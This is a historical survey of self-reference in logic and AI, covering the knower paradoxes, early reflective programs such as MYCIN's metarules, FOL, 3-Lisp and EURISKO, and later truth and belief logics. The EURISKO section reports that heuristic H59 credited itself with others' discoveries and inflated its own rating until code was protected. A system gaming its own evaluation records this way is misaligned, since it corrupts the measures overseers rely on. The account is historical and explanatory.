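This failure is also harder to notice from outside the agent. Montague's premises contradict each other, so nothing can satisfy them. But an agent that believes every sentence satisfies Thomason's conditions, and an engineer could describe it in a consistent theory without noticing that it was useless. Bolander's version of the theorem adds the condition that the agent never believes both p and ¬p, which makes the theory inconsistent too.

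### Perfect introspection

In 2003 Bolander proved a related result without assuming that the agent endorses its own beliefs, which suggests that this assumption is not the only source of the problem. His agent believes the theorems of arithmetic, draws the consequences of its beliefs, and never believes both a sentence and its negation. It may be ignorant about the world, but it has perfect introspection. Whenever it believes p, it believes that it believes p (positive introspection), and whenever it does not believe p, it believes that it does not (negative introspection).

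The proof again uses δ:

1. Suppose the agent believes δ. Since it believes that δ is equivalent to ¬B('δ'), it also believes ¬B('δ').
2. By positive introspection it believes B('δ') as well. It would then have contradictory beliefs, so the supposition is false and the agent does not believe δ.
3. By negative introspection it believes ¬B('δ').
4. It believes that ¬B('δ') is equivalent to δ, so it believes δ, which contradicts step 2.

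So no agent can meet all of these conditions. Even one with unlimited computing power would fail, because no consistent answer exists. The program looking for Mike's number, by contrast, fails for lack of a general procedure.

### What giving up a premise would cost

Dropping any one premise blocks the proof that uses it, but an agent would lose something each time.

If what an agent knows need not be true, K no longer stands for knowledge. We could learn that Ann knows the shop is shut and still not know whether it is. Replacing knowledge with belief avoids this problem, but then Thomason's theorem applies.

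The plan for telephoning Mike depends on something like Thomason's second condition, that the agent trusts its own beliefs, though this condition looks easier to abandon because people readily admit that some of their beliefs are false. The agent expects the directory to give it a belief about Mike's number, and it must be able to conclude that dialling that number will reach him. If it could never move from "I will believe that this is his number" to "this is his number", it would have little reason to look the number up.

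The proofs use arithmetic only to show that κ or δ is equivalent to a statement about itself, which involves calculating the result of substituting one expression for another. Perlis argues that an agent needs this ability even for ordinary conversation. For example, someone might say that they would have understood you if you had said "John is here" instead of "Mr Smith is here". An agent that couldn't reason about substitutions couldn't make sense of the remark.

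The proofs assume that an agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. This is strictly false of any person or program, but the proofs need only a few short inferences. Bolander's robot needs the same kind of inference to conclude that the black block is not on the dotted one, from knowing that the dotted block is on the black one and that no two blocks can each be on top of the other. Limits on time or memory tight enough to reliably prevent the paradox would also prevent much useful reasoning.

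Without positive introspection, an agent could know Mike's number but be unable to report that it does. If it lacked the number, it might not realise that it should look it up unless it had negative introspection. Giving up full negative introspection would still let the agent recognise many gaps in its knowledge, though not all of them. Tolerating contradictory beliefs would be more drastic, because the designer would have to replace classical logic with one in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

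A less drastic option is to keep all the principles for normal sentences and withhold them from pathological ones like κ, as later theories tried to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is not at all clear how to tell the two kinds apart.

### The turn to modal logic

Montague had hoped to use predicates. He pointed out that "the customary laws of predicate calculus may be employed" with them, whereas operators need special rules to prevent mistakes such as the one about people who share a telephone number. His theorem nevertheless became the standard argument for using operators.

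The argument has a solid technical basis. The modal logic S5, which many researchers have used as a logic of knowledge, contains operator versions of both of Montague's premises. It also has closure under consequence and negative introspection:

- Kp → p
- K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq)
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp
- If p is a theorem, so is Kp.

Deleting every K shows that the propositional form of S5, which has no variables for objects, is consistent. The three axioms become p → p, (p → q) → (p → q) and ¬p → ¬p, which are tautologies, and the rule only lets us infer p from p. A proof of a contradiction in S5 would therefore become a proof of a contradiction in ordinary propositional logic, which is impossible. This argument fails when K is a predicate, because deleting K from K('p') leaves a name instead of a sentence, and treating K('p') as equivalent to p gives Tarski's schema, which is inconsistent.

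Operators avoid the contradiction here because propositional modal logic has no counterpart of the diagonal lemma, so κ can't be constructed in it. A similar contradiction can still arise if the language can describe propositions. Holliday and Pacuit's logic can express the claim that the strangest proposition Bob believes is that Ann does not believe that very proposition. If Ann has negative introspection and is always right about her own beliefs, this claim leads to a contradiction by much the same steps as in Bolander's proof. But the claim is only an assumption about what Bob believes, so we can reject it and keep the logic. We can't do the same in arithmetic, because the equivalence for κ is a theorem there.

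Perlis's claim that these results diverted research towards modal logic has some independent support. In *Operators in the paradox of the knower*, Grim (1993) calls it "the current wisdom" that necessity and similar notions must be operators, and gives Kaplan and Montague's paradox as the reason. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* also treats the two results as a threat to approaches based on quotation. In 2003 Bolander still considered the operator treatment dominant and had no doubt that the inconsistency proofs were the reason.

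This is good evidence that the proofs damaged the reputation of predicates, but weaker evidence that they turned researchers away from using them. It consists of scholars' impressions, not a count of publications or accounts by people who changed their approach, and Perlis and Bolander were both arguing for predicates. Operators also had other advantages. Hintikka's modal logic of knowledge is a year older than Montague's theorem, and the possible-worlds interpretation gave such logics an intuitive meaning. A program can also decide whether a given formula of propositional modal logic is valid, which is impossible for predicate logic in general.

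The effect in AI was at most partial, since Bolander cites a dozen works from 1982 to 2003 that argue for predicates. Whether the preference for operators was a mistake also depends on whether operators remain safe once an agent can use them to talk about its own sentences. Perlis argued in 1988 that they do not.

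## The first programs that represented their own reasoning, 1976 to 1984

The programmers who first got a system to describe its own reasoning had more practical aims than Montague and Thomason. They wanted to find out why a medical program had given bad advice, shorten a formal proof, or keep a program from drawing useless conclusions. They also had to keep the description consistent with the program, which changed constantly as it ran. The logicians could ignore this problem because a formula and its code never change.

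### Rules about rules

TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis completed at Stanford in 1976, helped physicians build and correct MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. MYCIN's knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. To answer a question, such as the identity of an organism, MYCIN collected the rules whose conclusions addressed it and tried them one after another.

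Davis added metarules, or rules about these rules. One of them, in plain English, is: if the patient has a pelvic abscess, try the rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae (a family of gut bacteria) before the rules that mention gram-positive rods. The system applied any relevant metarules to MYCIN's list before trying the rules on it, so a metarule could reorder the rules or remove some of them. Because a metarule picks out rules by their content, it also covers rules added later. The system therefore had to read MYCIN's rules as well as run them, so each function in the rules had a template showing which position held the object, which the attribute and which the value.

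Metarules partly achieved McCarthy's earlier goal of improving a program by telling it things. Someone who wanted MYCIN to search in a different order could add a metarule instead of rewriting code.

TEIRESIAS also used MYCIN's rules to explain and correct MYCIN's conclusions. A user could ask why MYCIN needed a fact, and TEIRESIAS would display the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. If a physician disagreed with a diagnosis, TEIRESIAS went back through the rules behind it until the physician found an incorrect or missing rule. It then compared the physician's new rule with a summary of similar rules. For example, most rules about an organism's category that had conditions on the site of the culture and the type of infection also had one on where the organism had entered the body. If the new rule lacked this condition, TEIRESIAS offered to add it. TEIRESIAS computed its summaries from the rules,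 so they stayed accurate as the rules changed. The comparison could only detect that a rule was unusual, so the physician had to judge whether it was medically correct.

### A theory and its metatheory

Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, also from Stanford, was a program for setting up theories in first-order logic and checking proofs in them. He published his main account of it in 1980. A user could attach Lisp code or data to the symbols of a theory, so FOL could compute 2 + 3 by running an addition program instead of deducing the answer from axioms.

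One of FOL's theories, META, was about theories. Its terms for formulas, facts and proofs were attached to the data structures in which FOL stored those objects. To decide in META whether a formula was an equation, FOL could run a program on the stored formula. If FOL proved in META that a sentence was a theorem of some theory, a reflection principle let it add the sentence to that theory.

Suppose a theory of arithmetic contains the fact x + 2 = 5. Deducing x = 3 from the axioms takes several steps, such as subtracting 2 from both sides and simplifying each side. The user can instead prove once, in META, that whenever a linear equation is a fact of the theory, the sentence equating its variable with its solution is a theorem. FOL can then solve this equation, and any other of the same form, as follows:

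1. FOL moves to META, where the equation appears as a quoted formula, 'x + 2 = 5'.
2. It applies the general result to this formula.
3. It runs the attached programs. One checks that the formula is a linear equation, another computes the solution, and a third builds the formula 'x = 3'.
4. META now contains the statement that 'x = 3' is a theorem of the arithmetic theory.
5. By the reflection principle, FOL adds x = 3 to that theory.

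A mistake in the result in META or in the attached programs could add a false sentence to the theory.

META was itself one of FOL's theories, so it could also describe itself. Montague's contradiction does not carry over directly, because his proof needs the theory to contain the implication K('κ') → κ before it is settled whether κ is known. FOL's reflection principle is a rule that applies only after the theory has proved that a sentence is a theorem. In an ω-consistent theory of arithmetic, with provability in place of knowledge, such a rule yields no new theorems, because the theory proves that a sentence is provable only when the sentence really has a proof.

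Designers of logic programming languages later used similar rules. *Reflection in logic, functional and object-oriented programming* (Demers and Malenfant, 1995) describes two of them. The first allows B to be derived from A when there is a proof in the metalanguage that B is derivable from A, and the second allows the reverse inference. Demers and Malenfant found that languages built this way were relatively inefficient.

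### Reasoning as a kind of action

In FOL, a person decided when to move to META. Jon Doyle wanted the program to make such decisions itself. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), he started from the problem that a program can draw endless correct but useless conclusions from a large set of facts, and the facts give little guidance about which ones to draw. His solution was to treat drawing a conclusion as an action, so that a program could decide what to infer the same way it decided what else to do.

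To make this possible, the program had to describe its concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions, inferences, actions and skills to itself, all in one language. It also recorded the reasons for each belief, so that it could withdraw the belief if the reasons failed. It made decisions by constructing arguments for and against the options. For example, one policy might favour the method that worked last time, another might favour the one that needed the fewest resources, and a further reason might count against applying one of these policies in this case. The program could also deliberate about how to make the decision.

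The program acted on its self-descriptions, so a change to its recorded intentions would change what it did next. The record included the reasons for a choice, so the program could in principle explain why it had searched or planned in a certain way. This is near the top of McCarthy's levels of self-awareness, where predicates like "believes" and "wants" apply to "I".

Deliberation can't precede every inference, though, because deliberating itself consists of inferences. Doyle claimed only that inference sometimes deserves the care given to other actions, so routine inferences can proceed without deliberation. He warned that his techniques needed an unusually large amount of time, space and notation, and argued that designers of intelligent machines would have to accept this. The thesis is better evidence of what a self-describing reasoner would have to represent than of how well one would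 perform.

Doyle also knew that he had not said precisely what he meant by "the program" that inspected itself. The phrase could mean a text or the process of running it on a computer. He left this problem to others and mentioned that Brian Smith was working on it.

### Causal connection

Smith, who also wrote his thesis at MIT, studied the problem in the programming language Lisp. Lisp programs could already break Lisp programs into their parts. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith argued that to reason about itself, a program also needs a theory of itself, a connection between that theory and what it is doing, and a vantage point far enough away to see itself whole but close enough to see the details.

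Smith illustrated a missing connection with a drunk who lectures on the evils of drink without realising that the lecture applies to him. He required the connection to be causal and to run both ways. If you capsize a canoe in rapids and swim ashore to work out what went wrong, you need a description of what you were doing when you capsized, not a general description of yourself. Your conclusions must then change how you paddle. Smith observed that mathematical self-reference involves no causation, because mathematical systems don't run.

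Debugging programs already had both connections. They read the machine's records of its pending work, which are always accurate because the machine uses them to run the program, and they let a programmer change those records. But they lacked a good vantage point, because the debugger's own work went into the same records and its author had to keep it from interfering with them.

Lisp's metacircular interpreters had the opposite problem. An interpreter runs other programs by working through their expressions, and a metacircular interpreter for Lisp is itself written in Lisp. It fully describes how Lisp programs run, but this description isn't connected to the program that is actually running. If a program sets a variable to 3 and then starts a metacircular interpreter, the interpreter cannot look that value up.

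Before connecting the levels, Smith removed a confusion about quotation. In the Lisps of the time, adding 1 to the quoted numeral '2 gave 3, as though a numeral were a number. He designed a dialect, 2-Lisp, that distinguished structures inside the machine from the things they stand for, so that 3 is a number and '3 is a numeral. He then built the reflective language 3-Lisp on this dialect.

### A tower of interpreters

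In 3-Lisp, a metacircular interpreter runs the user's program, a second copy of that interpreter runs the first, a third runs the second, and so on without end. The user's program can also contain reflective procedures, which run as part of the interpreter one level up.

An interpreter of this kind keeps track of an environment and a continuation. The environment is a table of each variable's value. The continuation is what remains to be done with the result of the current expression. In (+ 11 (three)), for instance, the continuation of (three) is to add the result to 11. The current expression, the environment and the continuation together describe the state of the computation, and a reflective procedure receives all three.

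One of Smith's examples tests whether a variable has a value. Slightly tidied, it reads:

```
(define bound
  (lambda reflect [ [var] env cont ]
    (if (bound-in-env var env)
        (cont '$T)
        (cont '$F))))
```

The word "reflect" marks the procedure as reflective, and $T and $F stand for true and false. Suppose a program at level 0 has set x to 3 and now reaches the expression (bound x).

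1. The interpreter at level 1, which is running the program, looks up "bound" and finds that it is reflective.
2. For an ordinary procedure, the interpreter would now replace x by 3. Here it leaves x as it is and calls "bound" as though it were one of its own subroutines, passing on the argument as written, the environment and the continuation.
3. "Bound" is now part of the program at level 1, so the interpreter at level 2 runs it. In this procedure, "var" stands for the variable x itself, and "env" for the table that gives x the value 3. The test finds x in the table.
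4. "Bound" passes $T to the continuation. The program at level 0 carries on with "true" as the value of (bound x).

An ordinary procedure could not test whether x has a value, because the interpreter would look for the value before calling the procedure and raise an error if there were none. With "bound", a program could check whether it has an entry for Mike's telephone number before trying to use it, although a missing entry doesn't mean that the number can't be deduced from other entries.

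The separate level lets "bound" inspect the environment from outside. If "bound" ran at level 0, its own variables would go into the environment it was inspecting, a problem Demers and Malenfant call introspective overlap.

The causal connection also works in the other direction. Another of Smith's procedures, "quit", receives the continuation but never uses it, so the rest of the program does not run. Smith used the same method to write a simple debugger and to define basic parts of Lisp, such as "if" and the quotation operator, that a language designer would otherwise have to build in.

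A finite machine can run 3-Lisp because nearly all of the tower is idle in a predictable way. Each interpreter passes along the state of the program below it as an environment and a continuation, and builds up no other record of its own. The machine can therefore reconstruct any level that no reflective procedure has reached. It runs the user's program directly and keeps explicit records for only a few levels at the bottom. When a reflective procedure needs a level with no record, the machine creates the state that level would have had if it had been running all along. Smith reported that the program that does this took about fifty lines of 2-Lisp.

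The real machine performs simple operations such as addition directly, whereas in the imagined tower each interpreter leaves an addition to the interpreter above it, so the request would have to travel up through infinitely many levels.

Demers and Malenfant compare the tower with ordinary recursion. The factorial program has no fixed limit on how often it can call itself, but each run requires finitely many calls. Likewise, a well-written reflective program uses finitely many levels each time it runs. Wand and Friedman, in *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, later described the tower without using reflection. As Demers and Malenfant summarise it, only one interpreter is active at any time, and a list records where each interpreter above it should resume.

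The tower also shows how a model and a model of that model can fit together in a program, which Minsky could not explain in 1965. In 3-Lisp neither has to contain the other, because the machine builds each further model only when the program needs it.

### What a self-description leaves out

3-Lisp gives a program full access to its environment and continuation, but its self-description is incomplete. Smith distinguished what a description makes explicit from what it "absorbs", or relies on without describing. For example, an interpreter that doesn't represent continuations still runs programs in the right order because the machine running it does. Reflective procedures written for it could not change that order. 3-Lisp itself absorbs the activity of running a program, and Smith said he had no theory of what a process is.

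This gives some support to Smith's claim that perfect self-knowledge is impossible. Any description uses a particular set of concepts and depends on something outside it, such as the process that interprets it. We can describe that process too, but that description also needs something to interpret it. Case's robot, which copies its whole program onto a board, is not a counterexample, because the program is a finite, fixed text, and a complete copy of it doesn't describe what the robot is doing or what its records refer to. But Smith's argument about representation is philosophical and has no proof comparable to Tarski's or Turing's, and it doesn't show that any particular fact about a system must remain hidden from it.

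3-Lisp was narrower than Smith's own idea of reflection, which included an agent's reasoning about its behaviour and its situation in the world. A 3-Lisp program can find that x has no value, but nothing in the language represents the fact that x is Mike's telephone number or that the program needs it to make a call. 3-Lisp therefore mainly influenced other programming languages, and Demers and Malenfant trace a long line of successors.

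Smith returned to the wider subject in 1986 with *Varieties of Self-Reference*, which distinguished three abilities, each based on a different idea of the self. Autonymy is a system's ability to use a name for itself, which treats the self as a single thing. Introspection is its ability to represent its internal structure, which treats the self as a complex system. Reflection, as Smith now used the word, is its ability to consider itself as an agent in the world among other things.

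Smith connected these abilities to a problem that affects any system that acts. A robot can stop at an obstacle using the record "obstacle ahead", which doesn't mention the robot. The record is short and quick to use, but its meaning depends on which robot has it, so it will be false if sent to a robot facing the other way. To share the record, the robot must state whose "ahead" it means, and to act on a report from elsewhere, it must translate the report back into its own terms. Smith thought that causally connected self-reference lets a system move between these two forms. Self-reference therefore matters even when the subject is an obstacle.

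### Heuristics that change heuristics

Smith gave programs access to their state but did not say what they should change. Douglas Lenat was more interested in programs that improve themselves. His earlier program AM had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to the Lisp code that defined known ones. It used heuristics to choose which changes to try, but it could not find new heuristics when it moved into new areas of mathematics.

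A random change to a short Lisp definition often yields another meaningful concept because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. Heuristics written as large pieces of Lisp code do not have this advantage, and Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that changing them in the same way almost always produced useless rules. He therefore divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that a change to one slot was more likely to make sense.

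EURISKO represented everything in this format, from weapons in a war game to the heuristics and the procedure that selected the next task. Each kind of slot had a description too. Lenat separated facts about a thing from facts about the program's record of it. The entry for energy guns, for example, had a Worth of 100 and a MyWorth of 400, both reduced from 500. Worth fell because simulated ships could carry enough armour to resist these guns. MyWorth measured how useful the entry had been to EURISKO, and fell after the program had spent time on fruitless analogies with other weapons.

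EURISKO could apply heuristics to other heuristics in the same way as to weapons. In one case, it followed a heuristic that recommended generalising any rule that had often been successful. It selected a rule called H12 and replaced an "and" in one of the rule's conditions with "or". The new version appeared relevant much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. It tried these out cautiously and permanently kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions, along with a variant of another.

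EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets for a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, and the program used over a thousand hours of computer time. Its fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. The wins are strong evidence that EURISKO could help find good designs, but weaker evidence for the value of self-modification, because they don't show how much the program's new heuristics contributed.

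Lenat had mixed results in getting EURISKO to improve its own code. He had represented the control procedure explicitly for this purpose, but EURISKO's changes to it always caused bugs. The program had more success with Lisp functions that he had described using slots, because a slot indicated what its code was for and what form it should take. EURISKO found that it could sometimes replace a slow test for equality in its code with a faster, stricter one. Most such replacements were mistakes, but a few were improvements. This is further evidence that, to improve its own code, a program needs a useful description of what the code does as well as access to it.

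Lenat's paper confirms a frequently repeated story about EURISKO, in which one heuristic took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. A new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999 on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the researchers could not at first see why. They found that whenever the program produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO used these records to evaluate its heuristics, and H59 could change them. Any safeguard in the program could have been changed in the same way, so Lenat eventually put a small amount of code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

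Another new heuristic was to eliminate every heuristic the machine had created. Since the machine had created this one too, it applied to itself, and by luck EURISKO eliminated it early on. Like the designer's sentence about the striped block, it referred to itself because it was about everything of a certain kind. But it was an instruction, so deleting it left nothing to carry out, whereas deleting a sentence that implies its own falsehood does not settle whether the sentence was true.

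### Separate levels

Most of these designs kept the reasoner and its description on different levels, much as Tarski's hierarchy separates a language from statements about its truth. Metarules were about MYCIN's rules, META was normally about another theory, and each 3-Lisp interpreter ran the program below it. Doyle used a single language. Lenat saw no need to distinguish metarules from rules, but EURISKO later defined metarules as a separate group. According to Lenat, it created the group mainly for aesthetic reasons and kept it because metarules usually took much longer to run on rules than on other concepts. Because of H59, Lenat then had a reason to protect some code from everything else.

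Separate levels protect a description from interference, but they are awkward for everyday plans. To telephone Mike, a program needs the sentence "If someone's number is in the directory and I look it up, I will know it." Neither level can express this, because a theory about directories has no term for what the program knows, and a metatheory about formulas has no term for directories. A designer could copy the facts about directories into the metatheory, but the program would then do its planning there. If it also had to consider what it knew at that level, it would need either another level or, like META, a theory that describes itself. Perlis objected to such divisions and wanted an agent to use a single language for the world and its own beliefs.

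## Logics that let an agent describe its own beliefs, 1985 to 2003

Perlis wanted a single language because an agent working in a complicated world will sometimes make mistakes and have to reconsider its conclusions. To correct a conclusion, the agent must refer to one of its own statements, call it false, and perhaps identify the expression in it that needs changing. In 1985 Perlis argued that such an agent needs names for its own statements and a truth predicate that applies to them.

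A simpler design would delete any belief that turned out to be wrong. The non-monotonic logic that Doyle and Drew McDermott published in 1980, in which new facts can remove old conclusions, works roughly like this. If the system knows that Tweety is a bird and has no information that Tweety can't fly, it concludes that she can. If it then learns that she can't, it drops the conclusion and keeps no record of it. Perlis objected that the system then cannot reason about having been wrong. He described a reasoner that believes B, later learns that B is false, and remembers having believed it. This reasoner can conclude that "all my beliefs are true" was false when it believed B and may well still be false.

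### What a hierarchy of levels cannot express

In a hierarchy like Tarski's, a predicate applies only to sentences on lower levels. To write "John has a false belief", we must therefore choose a level for the belief, for instance

∃x₁ (B₂(John, x₁) ∧ False₂(x₁)).

But we may not know the level of John's false belief. A belief about the weather is on the lowest level, and a belief about one of Mary's beliefs is higher. We could try "for some level i, John has a false belief on level i", but then i is a variable of the language and needs its own level, although we meant it to range over all levels. We are left with an endless disjunction: John has a false belief on level 1, or on level 2, and so on.

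"John has no religious beliefs" is slightly easier to express, because an infinite set of sentences, one for each level, covers it. Kurt Konolige's formalism for planning allowed such sets. However, an agent can't use an infinite set as a single statement in an argument, deny it, or ask whether it holds, which Perlis notes would take forever.

Levels can also block a valid argument. In Perlis's puzzle, humans always tell the truth, and an investigator suspects that Id or Od is not human. Id says, "We both always tell only the truth." Od says, "That's not true." Suppose Id's statement is true. Then everything Od says is true, including that Id's statement is not true. So Id's statement is not true, and Id is not human. This conclusion involves no paradox, but as in Kripke's example of Nixon and Jones, the hierarchy cannot assign levels to both statements.

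### Moving negations inside the truth predicate

Without levels, Tarski's theorem rules out the schema True('p') ↔ p for all sentences. Perlis replaced it with one adapted from Paul Gilmore's work on set theory:

True('p') ↔ p*.

To obtain p*, we first rewrite each "if A then B" in p as "B or not A" and move all negation signs inwards until they stand directly in front of predicates. We then replace every ¬True('q') with True('¬q'). If p contains no negated use of "True", p* is equivalent to p, and the schema is the same as Tarski's.

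The replacement also gives the expected result for ordinary sentences that do contain one. Take "'1 = 2' is not true":

True('¬True('1 = 2')') ↔ True('¬(1 = 2)') ↔ ¬(1 = 2).

We can call this sentence true only if the negation of 1 = 2 is true. It isn't enough that 1 = 2 has not been assigned the value true.

Perlis proved that adding this schema to a consistent theory keeps it consistent. His proof builds a model in stages, as Kripke's did, but uses ordinary two-valued logic. At first "True" applies to nothing, and at each later stage it applies to every sentence p whose p* held at the stage before. Because p* contains no negated use of "True", applying the predicate to more sentences cannot make a true p* false. When the process ends, True('p') holds exactly when p* does. In this model True('p') also implies p, so we can add that implication to the theory without contradiction.

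Now let λ be the liar sentence, ¬True('λ'):

1. The schema gives True('λ') ↔ True('¬λ').
2. If both held, λ and ¬λ would both follow, which is impossible. So neither holds.
3. In particular, ¬True('λ').
4. This is λ itself, so the agent asserts λ.

The agent therefore accepts both λ and "λ is not true" without contradiction. Unlike Kripke's language, this one can express the liar's unusual status, since "neither λ nor its negation is true" is an ordinary statement in it. The agent also keeps classical logic, so it accepts "λ or not λ", though not "λ is true or its negation is true".

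It is still odd for an agent to assert something and deny that it is true. Perlis explained that "True" here has Kripke's sense of "grounded and true". A sentence is grounded if its truth value can be traced back to sentences that don't mention truth, and λ's can't. He expected the inconvenience to be as rare as liar sentences are in conversation. But an agent might also want to say "everything I have proved is true", which is false in this sense of "true" because the agent has proved λ. Perlis kept the premise of Montague's theorem that what is true is so, but gave up the premise that what is proved is true.

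An agent may hear liar sentences from others, so a designer can't avoid the problem by leaving them out of its memory. In another of Perlis's examples, Bill learns that John has been talking to Sue about him. "Well, whatever it was, I'm sure it's a lie," Bill tells her. Sue replies that John told her she could trust what Bill says. If Sue is a robot using Tarski's schema, she can derive a contradiction from this exchange. With the modified schema, she concludes only that neither statement is true.

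Sue can't avoid the paradox by treating other people's statements as sentences of a foreign language, because to understand them she must translate them into her own language, and the translations recreate the paradox. Nor can she decide in advance to ignore such statements, because until she has interpreted both, they might be as harmless as John saying that Bill has a lisp.

### Modal logic with substitution

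In 1988, Perlis argued that propositional modal logic escapes Montague's contradiction only because it can't describe the result of replacing one expression with another. He thought an agent needs this ability.

He therefore added an operator, Sub(P, Q, A), which asserts the result of replacing every occurrence of A in the sentence P with Q, except the last. For any sentence P, let N be ¬Sub(P, P, P). Then Sub(N, N, P) asserts the result of replacing the first two occurrences of P in N with N and leaving the last one in place, which is ¬Sub(N, N, P). Sub(N, N, P) is therefore equivalent to its own negation. This proof makes no assumptions about knowledge, so it shows only that no consistent logic can have this operator, much as Tarski's theorem rules out an unrestricted truth predicate.

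Perlis also showed that Montague's contradiction arises if we keep K as an operator and add the modified truth predicate, even though that predicate is consistent in ordinary logic. The agent can now say K True(x), "I know that x is true", with a variable in place of a particular sentence, so K and True together act as a knowledge predicate. Substitution lets us construct a sentence ρ equivalent to ¬K True('ρ'). Because K stands between the negation sign and "True", Perlis's rule leaves ρ unchanged, and so True('ρ') is equivalent to ρ. Therefore ρ is equivalent to ¬Kρ, which leads to Montague's contradiction. The proof doesn't use negative introspection, so it applies to S5 and to weaker logics of knowledge.

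Perlis concluded that operators lose their advantage once a language can describe its own sentences. But the second proof depends on how we extend the star rule to sentences containing K. If the rule treated ¬K True(x) as a negated use of "True", the step from True('ρ') to ρ would fail. The result is good evidence that operators need restrictions too, but it doesn't show that they are incompatible with every useful truth predicate.

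### A paradox of belief without self-reference

The philosopher Robert Koons argued that operators can lead to paradox even without quotation or substitution. In *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality* (1992), he discusses an offer adapted from Haim Gaifman. You can take box A, which is empty, or box B, which contains $100, and you get a $1,000 bonus if your choice is irrational. If taking A is irrational, it earns you $1,000, so it is the sensible choice. If taking A isn't irrational, it earns you nothing, so choosing it over $100 is irrational.

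Let p be the claim that A will earn you more than B, and let J mean "you are justified in believing that". Taking A is rational if you are justified in believing p, and irrational otherwise. Given the bonus, p is therefore true exactly when you are not justified in believing it:

p ↔ ¬Jp.

This equivalence has the same form as the one for κ, but it follows from the terms of the offer, and p contains no name or description of itself. If you understand the terms and can reflect on what you are justified in believing, you can reach a contradiction by much the same steps as in the proofs about knowledge and belief.

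In the usual modal logic of belief, where agents have perfect introspection and no contradictory beliefs, an agent never believes p ↔ ¬Bp. A defender of operators could therefore answer that no one can believe the terms of the offer. But the logic stays consistent only by excluding a belief that someone could apparently acquire by hearing those terms.

The offer also seems circular, because whether a choice is irrational depends on a bonus for irrational choices. But the circularity is in the situation, not in a sentence that describes itself. If Koons is right, restricting self-referential sentences will not remove every paradox of belief.

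### An agent with exactly two beliefs

Perlis suspected that the proofs of Montague and Thomason left out time. Suppose an agent has just two beliefs, A and B, and let C be the statement that the agent has exactly two beliefs. If the agent notices that C is true and comes to believe it, the agent then has three beliefs, so C becomes false. The agent observed itself correctly, but recording the observation changed what it had observed. Believing "I have at least two beliefs" would not have caused this problem.

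An agent should give up some beliefs about itself when it learns something new. For example, it should stop believing "I do not believe that the shop is open" once it believes that the shop is open. Other beliefs describe how it reasons in general, such as "if I believe p, and believe that p implies q, then I believe q". Learning about the shop should not make the agent give these up. Perlis called a theory dynamic if its general principles still hold when new beliefs are added and static if they may not, though he gave no exact criterion.

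His static theory treats belief as provability from a fixed set of axioms, and knowledge as belief that is also true in the modified sense. When the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. It knows that the cat is either on the mat or not on the mat. For a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence", the theory implies only that the agent believes that either the sentence or its negation holds, not that the agent knows this.

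A provability predicate describes one fixed set of axioms. If the agent learns a new fact and adds it as an axiom, the predicate still describes what the agent could prove before. This causes trouble with ordinary beliefs. An agent might have good reason to accept "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one" without believing that it has one. But if "believe" is replaced by "can prove", Löb's theorem implies that the agent can't prove the sentence unless it can already prove that it has an elder brother.

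The converse is also useful. An agent that accepts "if I had an elder brother, I would believe it" and finds no such belief can conclude that it has no elder brother. Perlis's dynamic theory can contain both kinds of statement for any sentences that don't mention belief. To prove the dynamic theory consistent, he took a model of the original theory and let the agent believe exactly the sentences true in that model, which makes both conditionals hold.

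In exchange, the agent loses much of its introspection, because the theory provides these principles only for beliefs about the world, not for beliefs about beliefs. Perlis left open how far one could combine them with an agent that can prove "I believe p" exactly when it can prove p. He also conceded that his dynamic version of belief was "not really one for a real-time agent at all". It describes a finished set of conclusions, so it cannot represent the moment when C becomes false.

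Perlis had repaired truth by moving negations inside the predicate, but this repair does not suit belief. He had tried a version of it for knowledge and abandoned it. When an ordinary sentence is not true, its negation is true, but an agent that doesn't believe the shop is open need not believe that it is shut. Under the modified rule, the agent could conclude that it believes "I do not believe that the shop is open" only if it believed that the shop is not open, so it could no longer recognise when it simply didn't know.

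### Restricting the axioms to safe sentences

The proofs of Montague and Thomason apply their principles to one peculiar sentence. A designer could therefore keep every principle but apply it only to sentences that can't cause trouble. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque took this approach in 1988, and Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended it in 1998. In *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments* (2003), Bolander proved the 1988 and 1998 results by a different method and strengthened them.

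Des Rivières and Levesque's theorem concerns what Bolander calls regular sentences. A sentence that doesn't mention knowledge is regular. So is any sentence built from regular ones with "not", "and" and "there is", and so is K('p') if p is regular. The predicate K may thus apply only to a quotation, never to a variable or to a description such as "the sentence obtained by this calculation". The quotation may have an open place for an ordinary object, as in

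∃x K('telephone(Mike) = x'),

which states that the agent knows Mike's number.

The theorem states that arithmetic remains consistent if we add these principles for all regular sentences: what the agent knows is true, the agent knows that what it knows is true, it draws the consequences of what it knows, and it knows arithmetic. The same holds for a set of principles about belief that includes Thomason's. The restriction to regular sentences excludes κ because the diagonal lemma constructs κ by applying K to a variable or a calculation, which regular sentences don't allow.

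"I do not know Mike's number" passes the test because it negates the formula above. So does "agent 1 believes that agent 2 has correct beliefs about when the train leaves". But "the user believes that the system says only what it believes" fails, because it is about everything the system says and so needs a variable. "I know nothing about the striped block" and "Bill knows everything Sue knows about cool jazz" fail for the same reason. In his thesis, Bolander tested eight formulas and found only three regular. Those three could be written equally well with a modal operator, and he observed that a designer who wanted only regular sentences might as well choose operators.

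Morreau and Kraus allowed variables in sentences of the form "there is an x such that P(x) and …", where P is a special predicate intended to pick out sentences. When P restricts x in this way, K may apply to x. The sentence about the system then becomes "for every x with property P, if the system says x, it believes x", which their rules allow.

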